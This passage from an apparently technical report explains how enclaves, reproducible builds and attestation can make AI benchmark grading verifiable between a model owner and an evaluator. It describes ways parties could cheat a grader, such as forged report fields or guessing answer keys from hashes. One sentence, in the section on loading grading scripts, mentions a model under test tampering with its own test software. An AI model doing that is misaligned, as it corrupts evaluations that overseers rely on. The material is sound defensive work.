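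The archive contains the grader and its libraries but not the Python interpreter, so the parties still have to pack everything into an image that the enclave can load. If they use Docker, they need `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH` again and the option `rewrite-timestamp=true`. Reproducible Builds notes that without this option, Docker leaves the dates of files inside the image unchanged. AWS's *Establishing verifiable security* demonstrates the remaining step on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's enclave service, where a conversion tool turns the Docker image into an enclave image and prints the measurements to expect. The tool is also a build input, so AWS pins its version and runs it in a container with a fixed digest.

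AWS says that the hash of its example image should stay the same over time, but the instructions don't ensure this. The instructions pin Ubuntu packages by version but download them from Ubuntu's live archive. One of these packages, `build-essential`, mainly installs the compiler, whose version isn't pinned. If a grader needs system packages, they should come from a dated snapshot of the archive, such as the one Debian keeps. Setting `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH` doesn't help, because the Debian and Ubuntu installer doesn't use it.

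### Finding the cause when the hashes differ

A mismatch between two hashes shows that something differs, but not what or how much. The parties can narrow it down by hashing every file in the two `app` folders and comparing the lists. If all the files match but the archives don't, the cause is the order of the files or their metadata. If one file differs, its name often suggests the cause. A changed `.pyc` file suggests a different timestamp. A changed launch script may contain the path of a different Python interpreter, which pip writes into the script's first line.

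Several tools automate this. Diffoscope unpacks archives, including nested ones, and displays their differences in readable form. Diffoci does the same for container images, and Solarin used it to trace the differences in one Python project to the `.pyc` files of three libraries. Reprotest repeats a build under deliberately varied conditions, so one party can find many problems before the other gets involved.

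If the cause is still unclear, the parties can change one condition at a time. Repeating the build on the same machine tests whether time or randomness changes the hash, and building in another directory tests whether paths do. Wilde and colleagues did this with Mystikos, software for running Linux programs in SGX enclaves. Its hash was stable over time but changed with the directory and the disk format. They recovered the original directory from the published binary and tried several disk formats, but the hash still didn't match. Unlike such outsiders, the two parties can ask each other for their complete build folders.

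### What went wrong in 115 enclave deployments

The best evidence of how enclave builds fail in practice is a study by Wilde and colleagues, who could reproduce only ten of 115 enclave deployments. They chose the deployments from 232 SGX projects and 35 marketplace products, leaving out those that were inactive, didn't use an enclave or weren't directly available to buy. For each one they looked for source code with build instructions and for a reference value, either a published measurement or one they could compute from a released binary.

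Of the 88 deployments that lacked at least one of these, 59 had published source code but no reference value, 7 had a reference value but no source code, and 22 had neither. Wilde and colleagues tried to build the other 27 from the published instructions. Two wouldn't compile because dependencies had disappeared, and seven gave the right measurement without help from the developers.

Most of the causes they could identify were mundane:

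- CCF, Microsoft's framework for running shared services in enclaves, compiled without trouble but gave the wrong measurement. The binary contained the path of a directory on Microsoft's build server, and the build matched once the developers had revealed it.
- Gramine, which runs ordinary Linux programs in SGX enclaves, came with instructions for Ubuntu 22.04. The developers had made the official release on Debian 11, with particular package versions, compiler flags and environment variables.
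- Ternoa, a blockchain project, had dependencies that even its own developers could no longer identify.
- Secret Network, another blockchain project, signed its SGX enclave with a key that it kept secret. Nobody without the key could reproduce the build, so users had to trust the developers even though the source code was public.
- Enclave versions of the web server Nginx and the database MongoDB generated a new security certificate during every build. The measurement covered the certificate, so even the developers could not have obtained the same measurement twice.

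The cause of 11 of the 17 failures remains unknown because the developers didn't reply. The identified causes therefore come from projects with responsive developers, and the other projects may have harder problems.

Wilde and colleagues also interviewed 12 developers of SGX software, half of them in academia. Only one treated reproducibility as a priority and would delay a release over it, while eight gave it little or no priority. Seven understood the word to mean that others could replicate published results or a program's output, and only three described building the same binary from source. The most common complaint, from six developers, was that they didn't control the whole build environment. One reported that an employee spent five to six weeks making an existing project reproducible. The developer who prioritized it said customers liked the idea until they learned how much work checking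 involved. Twelve volunteers are too few for reliable percentages, but their answers are consistent with the builds, which mostly failed because nobody had written down or published what was needed.

A small grader should avoid most of these problems. Two parties who both build it don't need a published reference value, the only thing missing from the 59 deployments with source code alone. They agree on the build script too, so neither relies on an undocumented server. The grader is written in Python and needs no compiler of its own. Most importantly, both parties want to check the result, whereas most of the interviewed developers were under little pressure to make checking possible.

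The parties have to keep secrets out of the image. If the grader needs a key to decrypt the two files, it can generate one each time it starts, so the key never affects the measurement. Trail of Bits describes this method for encrypted connections to SGX enclaves. The enclave puts a hash of its new public key into the attestation report's free field, so a party can confirm that it is sending data to the enclave it checked.

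### Choosing a build tool

Wilde and colleagues found that success varied with the build tool. Their comparison leaves out 31 academic projects, none of which was reproducible.

| Main build tool | Projects | Reproducible |
|---|---|---|
| Nix, Bazel or Yocto | 7 | 3 (42.9%) |
| Ready-made Docker image | 9 | 2 (22.2%) |
| Dockerfile | 11 | 2 (18.2%) |
| Not specified | 57 | 3 (5.3%) |

The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.012), but the top row contains only seven projects. Teams that care about reproducibility are also more likely to choose a tool designed for it, so the tool may explain only part of the difference.

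A Dockerfile is the most familiar choice, but Docker enforces none of the precautions in the worked build. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026), in *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, retried 5,298 Docker builds that had succeeded in 2023. Less than two years later, 72% still ran and none produced the original image hash. Nobody had set `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH`, so the hashes had little chance of matching, but the contents had changed too. In half of the images they could compare with the originals, more than a third of the files differed. Projects that followed the usual advice, such as pinning versions, did only slightly better. That advice mostly concerns the version numbers of packages named in the Dockerfile, and pinning those is much weaker than pinning everything by hash.

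Nix is a package manager that requires a hash for every download and builds each package in a sandbox without access to undeclared files or settings. For *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025), the same three researchers rebuilt about 710,000 packages from 17 snapshots of the Nix collection, dated 2017 to 2023. More than 99.6% of the packages in every snapshot still built, and between 69% and 91% were identical to the originals, except in one bad snapshot from 2020. The researchers took sources and dependencies from the Nix project's own store, so the high success rate also shows the value of keeping copies.

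The results for Python are encouraging for a grader. The reproducible share of Python packages rose from 28% in December 2017 to 98% in April 2023. It fell to 6% in June 2020, however, because an update changed how pip made `.pyc` files. That one change to a shared tool made thousands of builds unreproducible at once, which is another reason to leave these files out.

Even with Nix, identical inputs don't ensure identical outputs. *Nix* (2026) cites a rate of 99.99% for recreating build environments, well above the rate for the packages built in them. Arko and Asad (2026) explain in *Kettle* that a compiler or script can behave unpredictably even in a perfectly fixed environment. Developers can also misuse Nix. Trail of Bits found that Intel built its own SGX enclaves with Nix in a mode meant for development, without the full sandbox, and downloaded an installer without checking its hash.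 By default, Nix also fetches finished packages from the project's store when it can. Two parties who do this will get the same hash without having built anything, so they should use `--check`, which forces a rebuild and compares the results.

Guix, from the GNU project, works on the same principles as Nix but describes packages in the programming language Scheme. Its `guix challenge` command compares local builds with those on public servers, which suits two parties who want outside confirmation. Nix has the larger package collection, so it is more likely to already have the parser.

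Bazel, a build tool from Google, tracks the hash of every input and runs each build step in isolation. It works well for large programs in several languages. It adds a lot of configuration for a grader of a few hundred lines, and it doesn't supply the operating system, which the parties would have to build with another tool.

StageX offers compilers and programming languages as container images that its maintainers build reproducibly from source. A Dockerfile can start from these images, so the parties can keep a familiar format and use a base that outsiders can rebuild. Arko and Asad use StageX for every release of their build software. StageX is younger and smaller than Nix, and none of the deployments in Wilde and colleagues' sample used it.

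For the archive in the worked build, a strict Docker script is good enough. Nix, Guix or StageX becomes worth the effort when the parties also want to rebuild the base image. Pinning that image by digest gives both parties the same bytes, but doesn't show whether those bytes came from the published source. When Solarin tried to rebuild an official Go image from its Dockerfile, two of the five layers differed. Only dates and other metadata seem to have caused this, but a party that sees just the hashes can't tell whether a layer differs because of a date or a back door.

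### The operating system beneath the grader

The advantages of a small grader don't extend to the operating system it runs on. In a virtual-machine enclave, the measurement can cover the firmware, the Linux kernel and all the system software as well as the grader. The parties didn't write this other software, which is thousands of times larger than `grade.py`.

The kernel is another source of variation. Its documentation on *reproducible builds* warns that the kernel's version string can depend on the state of the Git folder, even when the code is identical. Linux also starts from a small archive of files in a format called cpio, which can record the numbers that a particular disk assigned to each file. Reproducible Builds recommends passing the archive through a second program that removes these numbers.

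Whole virtual machines can be reproducible, although one developer whom Wilde and colleagues interviewed considered this "virtually impossible" to guarantee. In their study, 4 of the 14 non-academic deployments on AMD's SEV-SNP were reproducible, compared with 6 of the 65 on SGX, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.099). Secret Network's newer version for SEV-SNP was among the four. On Intel TDX, which reports five measurements, only two of Secret Network's matched, and nobody has explained the other three.

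In *Reproducible builds for confidential computing*, Poll and Meyer showed that a complete system can be built reproducibly, from source code to reference values. They used Nix with mkosi, a tool for making Linux system images. The two parties could adapt such an image and remove everything the grader doesn't need. They can't do this on a service such as Google's Confidential Space, which supplies its own closed system image that outsiders cannot rebuild.

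SGX avoids much of the problem because it leaves the operating system outside the measurement. But a Python program can't easily run in an SGX enclave by itself. It needs a supporting layer such as Gramine, which becomes part of the measured code and has to be reproducible too.

### Trusting the compiler

Two parties can follow every step, get the same hash and still have a compromised program if their compiler is compromised. Ken Thompson described this attack in the 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Thompson's compiler had two hidden additions. One inserted a back door whenever the compiler compiled the system's login program. The other inserted both additions whenever the compiler compiled its own source code, so they survived even after someone deleted them from that source. Even a Python grader is exposed, because a C compiler produced its interpreter, and a back door in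 the interpreter could alter verdicts.

David A. Wheeler's method of diverse double-compiling can detect hidden code in a compiler. Let A be the suspect compiler, s its source code and T an unrelated compiler, and let A(s) be the file that A produces from s. If A is a faithful build of s and compilation is deterministic, then A(s) = A. The tester compiles s with T to get a new compiler, B = T(s). B's bytes differ from A's because T generates different machine code, but B should behave the same way. The tester then compiles s with B. Under the same conditions, B(s) is bit-for-bit identical to A. A mismatch means that A contains hidden code or that one of the assumptions is wrong. The test can miss an attack only if T contains matching hidden code, which is unlikely if different people wrote T.

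A more thorough solution is bootstrapping, which starts from a program small enough for a person to check every byte, rather than from a large compiled one. That program is used to build a slightly more capable one, and so on up to a modern compiler. Since 2023, Guix has been able to build its packages from a 357-byte program. Trail of Bits notes that the Nix collection is also built from a small, easily audited seed.

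This attack is unlikely in a grading dispute, because a model owner would have to corrupt a compiler that thousands of other people use, years in advance, to gain a few points on one test. It would be much easier to give the other party a ready-made build image that contains an altered compiler. Trail of Bits found that users who wanted to reproduce the enclave of MobileCoin, a payment network, had to use a build image from MobileCoin itself. The two parties should therefore refuse compiled files from each other and get their tools from a source that neither controls.

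## How does the grader's hash get into the signed report?

Once both parties have built the grader to the same hash, they need the enclave's hardware to confirm that this grader did the grading. But the hardware hashes the memory pages or files loaded into the enclave at startup without distinguishing the grader from other software, and the grading script may not be among them. How much the parties can learn about the grader from a matching measurement therefore depends on the platform and on when the script is loaded.

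### What each platform measures

Intel SGX builds an enclave one memory page at a time. According to slides from INCOSE IL, an Israeli systems engineering society, it logs each page's contents, position and security flags. The measurement, called MRENCLAVE, is a 256-bit hash of this log. The processor instruction *EEXTEND* adds 256 bytes at a time, together with their position in the enclave, so moving code to another address changes MRENCLAVE even if the code stays the same. After startup, according to Intel (2016), other software on the machine can't change how the enclave's code behaves without detection.

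AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) describes how the operator's hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, launches a virtual machine on SEV-SNP. The hypervisor asks the chip's firmware to copy data into the new machine's memory, and the firmware adds everything it copies to a running hash. The firmware finalizes this hash, called the measurement, before the machine runs its first instruction. The operator can still load the wrong program, but the measurement will then differ from the expected value.

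On Intel TDX, the launch measurement covers much less. Intel (2025) says that the pages loaded at launch typically contain a virtual BIOS, the small program that starts the operating system, and that most other code arrives later. The launch register, MRTD, can therefore match even if the Linux kernel and the grader both differ from the agreed ones. TDX has four more registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3, for recording software that loads after launch. Each program in the startup sequence has to hash the next one and record the hash before starting it. If any program skips this step, the registers don't reliably identify the software that follows.

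AWS Nitro Enclaves start from a single image file. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* lists six measurements, called PCRs. PCR0 covers the whole image, PCR1 the kernel and startup files, and PCR2 the application, which would include the grader. The other three identify the account role, the server that launched the enclave, and the certificate that signed its image, so changing the grader's code would not change them.

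| Platform | Fixed at launch | Extendable afterwards | Data field for the software inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | MRENCLAVE | None | 64 bytes |
| AMD SEV-SNP | Launch measurement | None | 64 bytes |
| Intel TDX | MRTD | RTMR0–RTMR3 | 64 bytes |
| AWS Nitro | PCR0–PCR4, PCR8 | PCR16–PCR31 | At least 512 bytes |

### How a register records several programs

Software can't write a value directly into an extendable register. It can only extend the register with the hash of something new:

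new = H(old || digest)

Here H is the hash function, || joins two strings, and the digest is the hash of the program or file being recorded. On TDX, the registers start at zero and H is SHA-384, as enclaive's *Attestation Report* explains. After the enclave records file a and then file b, the register contains H(H(0 || H(a)) || H(b)).

Recording b first gives a different value, which matters because the order can determine what runs. If a loader installs the agreed grader and then a patch that replaces its comparison function, the patched function does the grading. If the loader installs the same two files in the opposite order, the agreed grader overwrites the patch. A register that ignored order would have the same value in both cases.

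The rule also stops a program from erasing earlier entries. To return a register to the reference value, a lenient grader would have to find a digest that produces that value, which is infeasible with a secure hash function. To check a register, a party repeats the calculation on the list of recorded digests, in order, and compares the result with the register. The list needs no protection, because a false list gives the wrong result.

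Nitro's PCR0 is a simple case, with a single extension from zero. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) gives the formula:

PCR0 = SHA384(48 zero bytes || SHA384(kernel || command line || startup files || application))

When Trail of Bits put the command line before the kernel in an image, PCR0 changed, as it should. But the formula for PCR0 joins the sections without marking where each one ends. Moving bytes from the start of the application section to the end of the startup section therefore leaves the joined string and PCR0 unchanged. Trail of Bits knew of no way to exploit this, but recommends checking PCR1 and PCR2 as well, since those would change. Extending a register once per file avoids the problem because each digest then covers only one file.

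### Grading scripts that arrive after launch

The simplest way to get the grader's hash into the report is to put the grader in the image. On Nitro, PCR0 and PCR2 then cover `grade.py` and its libraries. On SGX and SEV-SNP, the launch measurement covers them if the launch process loads them into memory, but not if they sit on an unhashed disk. On TDX, the run-time registers cover them if every program in the startup sequence records the hash of the next. However, any change to the grader requires building a new image and computing new reference values.

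Many systems instead start a general-purpose image and upload the script later. Suppose the image contains Linux, a Python interpreter and a short loader that runs any script it receives. Both parties build the image themselves to get a reference value for the launch measurement. The owner then uploads a one-line script, `print("450 out of 500")`, and the enclave runs it and returns the score. The launch measurement in the report still matches the reference value, because it covers only the image and would be the same for any uploaded script.

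To close this gap, the loader has to record the script before running it:

```
script = receive_upload()
digest = sha384(script)
extend_register(3, digest)
run(script)
```

If nothing else uses register 3, its final value should be SHA384(48 zero bytes || SHA384(script)), which both parties can compute in advance. The launch measurement still matters because it shows that the loader contains these lines.

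The loader must run the same bytes it hashed, since someone could replace a file on disk between the two steps. It should hash the whole archive `grader.tar` and not only `grade.py`, because a modified copy of SymPy could change the verdicts without changing the script's hash. Python must also be unable to load modules from outside the archive. On Nitro, the loader has to lock the register after extending it, because the signed report lists only locked registers. The requests for extending and locking are `ExtendPCR` and `LockPCR`, according to documentation on Rust Digger, an index of software packages.

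SGX and SEV-SNP have no extendable registers, so the loader has to put the script's hash in the report's data field. This is riskier, because any program that can request a report can choose what goes in that field. A malicious script could request its own report and fill in the agreed grader's hash. An extendable register prevents this, because the loader has already recorded the script's real hash and the script can't remove it. If the parties rely on the data field, the loader must run the script in a sandbox where it can't request reports.

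On SEV-SNP, the hypervisor can also supply 32 bytes of "host data" at launch, which the firmware includes in every report. This is enough for a SHA-256 hash of the agreed grader. But the operator chooses the value, so it doesn't prove which grader ran unless the measured loader rejects any script with a different hash.

Putting the grader in the image doesn't help if someone can change it later. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that allows SSH logins. An administrator could change the code after the hardware has signed the hash, so the image has to leave out SSH and similar tools. They also speculate that an enclave would halt if a model under test tampered with its own test software, because the hash would no longer match. None of the four platforms does this by itself. A launch measurement doesn't change when the code in memory does, so the enclave would need another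 program that keeps rehashing the code and stops the run if the hash changes.

For two parties with one small grader, putting the grader in the image is better because it leaves them less code to review. Uploading makes sense if they expect to run many graders, or if one party wants to keep part of its grader secret.

### Building the run record

The run record ties the score to particular outputs and answers. For the test with 500 outputs, it could look like this:

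| Field | Contents | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Grader | Hash of `grader.tar` | Use of a different program |
| Settings | Hash of the settings file | Use of the same program with a different tolerance or extraction rule |
| Answer key | H(evaluator's salt \|\| answer key) | A change of answers after the evaluator has committed to them |
| Outputs | H(owner's salt \|\| outputs) | A change of outputs after the owner has committed to them |
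| Verdicts | Three totals and a salted hash of the full list | A change to the score |
| Session | A nonce from each party and the hash of the enclave's public key | Reuse of a report from another run |

The settings need their own field, or at least a place in the grader's archive, because a hash of the code alone would be the same under both of Math-Verify's settings. Both data files should also include a question number on every line. Otherwise one missing line could misalign all the later answers, and the enclave would still sign the resulting score.

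The salts are there because someone can easily recover a short file from its plain hash by guessing the contents. If an answer key had ten answers, each a letter from A to D, the owner could hash all 4¹⁰ (about a million) possible keys on a laptop in seconds and see which hash matched. With 500 answers there are about 10³⁰¹ possible keys, far too many to try. But an owner with a strong model may already be sure of 490 answers. If those are right, only about a million keys remain, and the owner can use the hash to find the other ten answers.

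Publishing a separate hash for each answer would be worse. Every C has the same hash, so four calculations would reveal the entire key.

The evaluator adds a salt r, a string of 32 random bytes, to the answer key K before hashing and publishes the commitment C = H(r || K). The owner can't test guesses for K without knowing r. If the evaluator later reveals r and K, anyone can confirm that they produce C. Collision resistance prevents the evaluator from finding a different key that produces the same commitment. The salt must have a fixed length because otherwise the evaluator could later claim that the first few answers were part of the salt. Nitro's joined sections are a problem for the same reason.

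The owner commits to its outputs in the same way. Both parties then encrypt their files and salts and send them to the enclave. The enclave recomputes both commitments and grades only if both match the published values.

The list of verdicts has to stay secret as well. If the owner learned that its answer of C to question 17 was correct, it would know the reference answer. The evaluator could likewise infer the owner's output for every question marked correct. The record should therefore publish only the number of correct answers, incorrect answers and answers without a verdict. In place of the full list, it can include the hash H(evaluator's salt || owner's salt || list). Neither party can use this hash to test guesses, since each knows only its own salt. In a dispute, a neutral person with both files and both salts could repeat the grading and check the list against the hash.

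A nonce is a random number used only once. *Nitro Enclaves Attestation Process*, Rust Digger's copy of AWS's technical notes, explains that a nonce shows the report comes from a live enclave and is not an old one being reused. Without it, an owner could present a report from an earlier test that went better. The enclave must also stop after one run, because an owner who could change one output and resubmit the file could often tell from the change in the score whether the new answer was right.

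The finished record is too long for the report's data field on most platforms, so the enclave puts a hash of the record there instead. On SEV-SNP the field holds 512 bits, the length of a SHA-512 hash. The enclave publishes the record itself alongside the report.

### What each party checks

The parties need two reports from the same enclave, one to decide whether to send their data and the other to decide whether to accept the score. AMD's firmware, for example, lets the software inside the enclave request any number of reports at any time.

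Before sending its file, each party checks that:

- the signature leads back to the manufacturer's root certificate, which the party obtained from the manufacturer and not from the other party;
- the report contains the nonce that the party has just chosen;
- debugging is off;
- every measurement equals the reference value that the party computed itself;
- the firmware is no older than the party is willing to accept;
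- the report includes the hash of the grader, if the grader wasn't in the image;
- the other party has already published its commitment.

The party then encrypts its file with the public key in the report, so only this enclave can read it. AWS's *Verifying the root of trust* gives a fingerprint of the AWS root certificate, which makes it easier to check that a downloaded copy is genuine.

Debugging needs its own check because it can let the operator read the enclave's memory. AMD's report shows whether the launch policy allows debugging. A Nitro enclave in debug mode reports only zeros for its PCRs, so a party that compares them with its reference values will notice. Those values should come from the party's own build. Trail of Bits found that AWS's command for reading measurements from an image file interprets some malformed files differently from the hypervisor that runs them, so a party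 shouldn't rely on it for an image the other side supplied.

When the score arrives, each party repeats these checks on the new report and also confirms that:

- the hash of the published run record equals the value in the data field;
- the record names the same public key as the earlier report;
- the grader and settings are the agreed ones;
- both commitments equal the ones published before the run;
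- the three totals add up to 500 and give the announced percentage.

The certificate used to sign a Nitro report expires three hours after it's issued, according to AWS, so a standard check will reject the report as out of date if a regulator checks the score a year later. The regulator has to test instead whether the certificate was valid when the enclave made the report. The parties can help by saving the full chain of certificates and posting the report to a public, timestamped log before the certificate expires.

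### The Attestable Audits protocol

Schnabl and colleagues built a system that binds a test result to hashes of the model, the test code and the dataset. It runs the model inside the enclave, whereas the example with 500 finished outputs only needs to run the grader. The protocol works as follows:

1. The enclave starts from a public image, creates a key pair and publishes an attestation report containing its public key.
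2. The owner checks the report, encrypts its model for that key and sends it. The evaluator does the same with its test code and dataset.
3. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither party's code can interfere with the program that calculates the hashes.
4. The test code returns one overall result. The enclave hashes the inputs, requests a report containing the hashes, publishes it with the result and shuts down.

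The test code, including any grader, arrives after the enclave launches. The PCRs therefore identify only the program that receives and hashes the test code, and the signed hashes identify the code. The protocol can also link the score to the model that customers use. A separate enclave loads the model, checks that its hash matches the audited model's, and signs each reply together with the score.

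The published version has some gaps that matter in grading disputes. Schnabl and colleagues write that the report binds the inputs to the result, but in their pseudocode the signed data contains only the two input hashes, and the enclave publishes the result separately. An implementation that followed the pseudocode exactly would let someone replace the score next to a valid report. Adding the result to the signed data would fix this. The pseudocode also hashes the test code and the dataset together, so if the hash changes between two tests, outsiders can't tell whether the grader or the questions changed. It includes no nonces, though they say they left out protection against reused reports for brevity and that real systems need it.

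Their prototype ran the compressed 8-billion-parameter Llama model on AWS Nitro. Besides the MMLU questions, they tested it on summaries and toxic content, and compared its speed and cost with those of ordinary machines.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| No enclave, 8 cores, same hourly price as the enclave | 3.54 | $3.01 |
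| GPU, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave slowed the model by only about 10%. It roughly doubled the cost because Nitro needs a larger server, part of which stays outside the enclave. The lack of a GPU raised the cost far more. Schnabl and colleagues describe the cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but this figure is for an ordinary processor without the enclave. With the enclave, the ratio is about 48. They expect enclaves that support GPUs to reduce it to about 5.

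This overhead comes from running a language model. A deterministic grader that compares 500 finished outputs with 500 answers needs very little computing, so it would take little time even in a slow enclave. A model judge would have the same overhead as the model in the prototype.

Nitro also requires more trust in one company. Trail of Bits points out that AWS owns both the servers and the key that signs the reports, whereas with SGX a cloud company runs the servers and Intel controls the key. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating a test on several platforms so that readers can choose which report to trust. Repeating the test makes the score harder to fake but the data easier to steal, because a weakness in any one platform would expose the data.

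### Double-blind evaluations in practice

In 2024, OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, piloted a two-party evaluation with the UK AISI and the AI company Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the pilot. It used the old open model GPT-2 and five rows from a public biology dataset as stand-ins for the secret data. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud and combined AMD SEV-SNP with an NVIDIA H100, a GPU that supports enclaves.

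A researcher first wrote the test code using mock versions of the model and data. Staff on both sides then had to review, approve and sign the code before the enclave would run it. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call, including only 1 minute and 11 seconds to move the files, run the test and return the result. The two organisations spent most of the time agreeing on the code, even though the test was tiny and contained nothing secret.

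The first evaluations with real secrets followed in 2026. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced that outside organisations had tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without seeing its weights or showing Google their prompts. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, used unreleased prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry group MLCommons. The prompts covered topics such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore.

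The enclave in the AVERI test was a virtual machine on Google's cloud, with Intel TDX protecting the main memory and an H100 running the model. It contained Google's Confidential Space operating system, Google's software for running Gemini, NVIDIA's attestation tools and OpenMined's PySyft. OpenMined says PySyft managed how each party's code was submitted, approved and run.

In the approval procedure Trask and colleagues describe, each party obtains and checks an attestation report, then uploads its code and secret files. PySyft shows each party the other's code, possibly with parts hidden, and runs the code only after both have approved. The party that rents the machine can switch it off but has no other special powers. The parties decide in advance whether one or both will receive the result.

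In this design the code arrives after launch, so the launch measurement identifies PySyft but not the test. The two parties know which code they approved, but an outsider would need a hash of that code in the signed report, and the paper doesn't describe adding one.

In the paper's overview diagram, the enclave sends only overall scores to the evaluator, but in the experiment AVERI's staff decrypted the model's responses and graded them themselves. The enclave could therefore provide evidence of how the model produced its responses, but not of how AVERI graded them. Google, which couldn't see the prompts or responses, had to trust AVERI's verdicts. Grading by hand probably suited the test, since judging whether a response about weapons is harmful is harder than matching a multiple-choice letter. But it means the best-known double-blind evaluation did not attest a grader.

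Trask and colleagues had hoped to run Gemini using only functions from open-source libraries, so that AVERI could inspect the code or limit it to a list of safe functions. They acknowledge that replacing Google's proprietary functions was too much work, so AVERI accepted that some of the code would remain uninspected.

The operating system was another weak point. Outsiders can't rebuild it exactly because each build uses a private signing key as an input, but Google publishes the source code and reference values, and outsiders have validated the build process.

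Google's services also signed and checked the attestation report. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this increases the trust placed in Google. They argue that, in general, a cloud company and a chip manufacturer would have to collude to break an enclave. That argument is weaker here because Google also owned the model, and the prompts had to stay hidden from Google. An evaluator who wanted more independence could insist on a cloud that the model owner doesn't run, as in the 2024 pilot, and check the chip manufacturer's signature itself.

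## What can change a verdict when the code is identical?

The signed run record shows both parties which grader produced the score, but the same code can give different verdicts when it is run again. A verdict can also depend on how the processor rounds numbers, on settings the program reads from its environment, and on the machine's speed. This matters because a neutral person may repeat the grading on another machine in a dispute, or a regulator may do so a year later, and both would expect the same 500 verdicts. *OPEN-1B* (2026), a project for auditing a language model's training, calls a computation deterministic if it returns the same result every time on one machine, and bitwise reproducible if different hardware also gives exactly that result. A grader can be deterministic without being bitwise reproducible.

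### How rounding flips a verdict

Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, which are whole numbers multiplied by a power of two. The common format, double precision, allows 53 binary digits for the whole number. It can hold 0.5 exactly, as 1 × 2⁻¹, but not 0.1, just as no finite decimal equals 1/3. The computer stores the nearest available number instead, about 0.1000000000000000056.

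Arithmetic adds more rounding, because the exact sum of two stored numbers often falls between two numbers that can be stored. IEEE 754, the standard that nearly all processors follow, defines five ways to round (Saiki, Zorn and colleagues, 2026, *When Double Rounding is Correct*). The usual one picks the nearest number that can be stored or, in a tie, the one whose last binary digit is 0.

Suppose a grader gives partial credit for each part of an answer and accepts any answer with a score greater than 0.6. One output earns 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on three parts and nothing on the rest. The verdict depends on which two numbers the grader adds first:

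```
(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3  =  0.30000000000000004 + 0.3  =  0.6000000000000001   accept
0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)  =  0.1 + 0.5                  =  0.6                  reject
```

In the first line, both sums fall exactly halfway between two representable numbers, and the tie rule rounds both up. In the second line, the errors in 0.2 and 0.3 cancel. The true total is 0.6, so the grader should reject the answer.

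The two totals differ by only about one part in 10¹⁶, which matters only when a score is right at the threshold. This happens often in grading because people choose round numbers for both the weights and the pass mark, whereas measured quantities would almost never land so close to a threshold.

### Where the differences come from

Threads are the most familiar cause of changes in the order of addition. *Reproducible LoRA Inference Through Deterministic Split-K Reduction* (2026) examines GPU code in which groups of threads each add a partial result to a shared total, in an order that can vary from run to run. In its example, the sum of 10³⁰, −10³⁰ and 1 is 1 if the two large numbers are added first, but 0 if 1 is first added to −10³⁰, because 1 is too small to change such a large number.

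A program with a single thread can have the same problem, because modern processors add several numbers at once. Their vector instructions handle two double-precision numbers at a time on Arm and four or eight on Intel and AMD (Jónasson, *Randompack*, 2026). A compiled loop may keep a separate running total for each position and combine the totals at the end, so the processor's vector width can determine the order of addition. Changing the order often changes the result of a long sum. In *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (2026), 39 of 45 sums gave different results when computed in two different orders.

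The Python version can also change a verdict. Since version 3.12, Python's built-in `sum` has corrected for rounding errors. For the list 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 it returns 0.6, while older versions return 0.6000000000000001. The hash of `grader.tar` is the same under either version because the archive leaves out the interpreter, but the measurement of a complete image differs.

Many processors can also multiply two numbers and add a third in one step, called a fused multiply-add (FMA). *Valori* (2025) explains that an FMA rounds once, while separate steps round twice. In double precision, 0.1 × 10 − 1 gives 0 in separate steps, because the product rounds to 1. With an FMA it gives about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷, so a grader that tests whether the difference is zero would change its verdict. Ordinary Python code multiplies and adds separately, but compiled libraries may use FMAs. *Lessons Learned on the Path to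 Guaranteeing the Error Bound* (2024) warns that compilers differ in when they use FMAs, and that future versions may use them where current versions don't.

Two libraries can return slightly different logarithms, exponentials or trigonometric values for the same input. IEEE 754 requires correct rounding, meaning the exact result rounded once, for addition, multiplication, division, square roots and FMAs, but not for these other functions. *Lessons Learned* describes a logarithm that came out as 88.4999… on a CPU and 88.5 on a GPU. A grader that accepts values of at least 88.5 would accept only the GPU's result.

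The same library can give different results on different processors. The GNU C library, standard on most Linux systems, has roughly a dozen architecture-specific versions of its main mathematical functions, according to *Faster Math Functions, Soundly* (2021). One file can contain several versions, and the library checks which instructions the processor supports before selecting one at run time. *The pitfalls of verifying floating-point computations* warns against expecting logarithms and similar functions to behave consistently across libraries, processor makers or processor models. Zanella (2026) fixed an extreme case in *Fix x86_64 tanh _FloatN aliases binding to the FMA variant*. In release 2.44, some calls to the hyperbolic tangent function skipped the check and always used the version that needs fused multiply-add (FMA) instructions, so a file with the same hash worked on some machines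 but crashed on older processors without FMA.

Cloud users may not notice that their hardware varies. In one stage of *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), a machine-learning experiment, 1,266 successful runs used one generation of AMD processors, 205 used Intel processors, 61 a newer AMD generation and 28 other types. In an earlier stage, the same random seed hadn't given bit-identical results across containers. A later replay failed because some coordinates differed by one unit in the last place, the gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers. The experimenters tried to pin the math library, but the setting took effect only on Intel processors.

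| Cause | Does the hash of a complete image fix it? | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Order of addition across threads | No | Scheduling, number of processor cores |
| Order of addition in vector instructions | Only if the library has a single version of the loop | Processor model |
| FMA chosen by the compiler | Yes | Nothing, on processors that support it |
| Inexact math functions | Only if the library has a single version of each function | Processor model |
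| Routine selected at run time | No, it covers every routine but not the selection | Processor model, environment variables |

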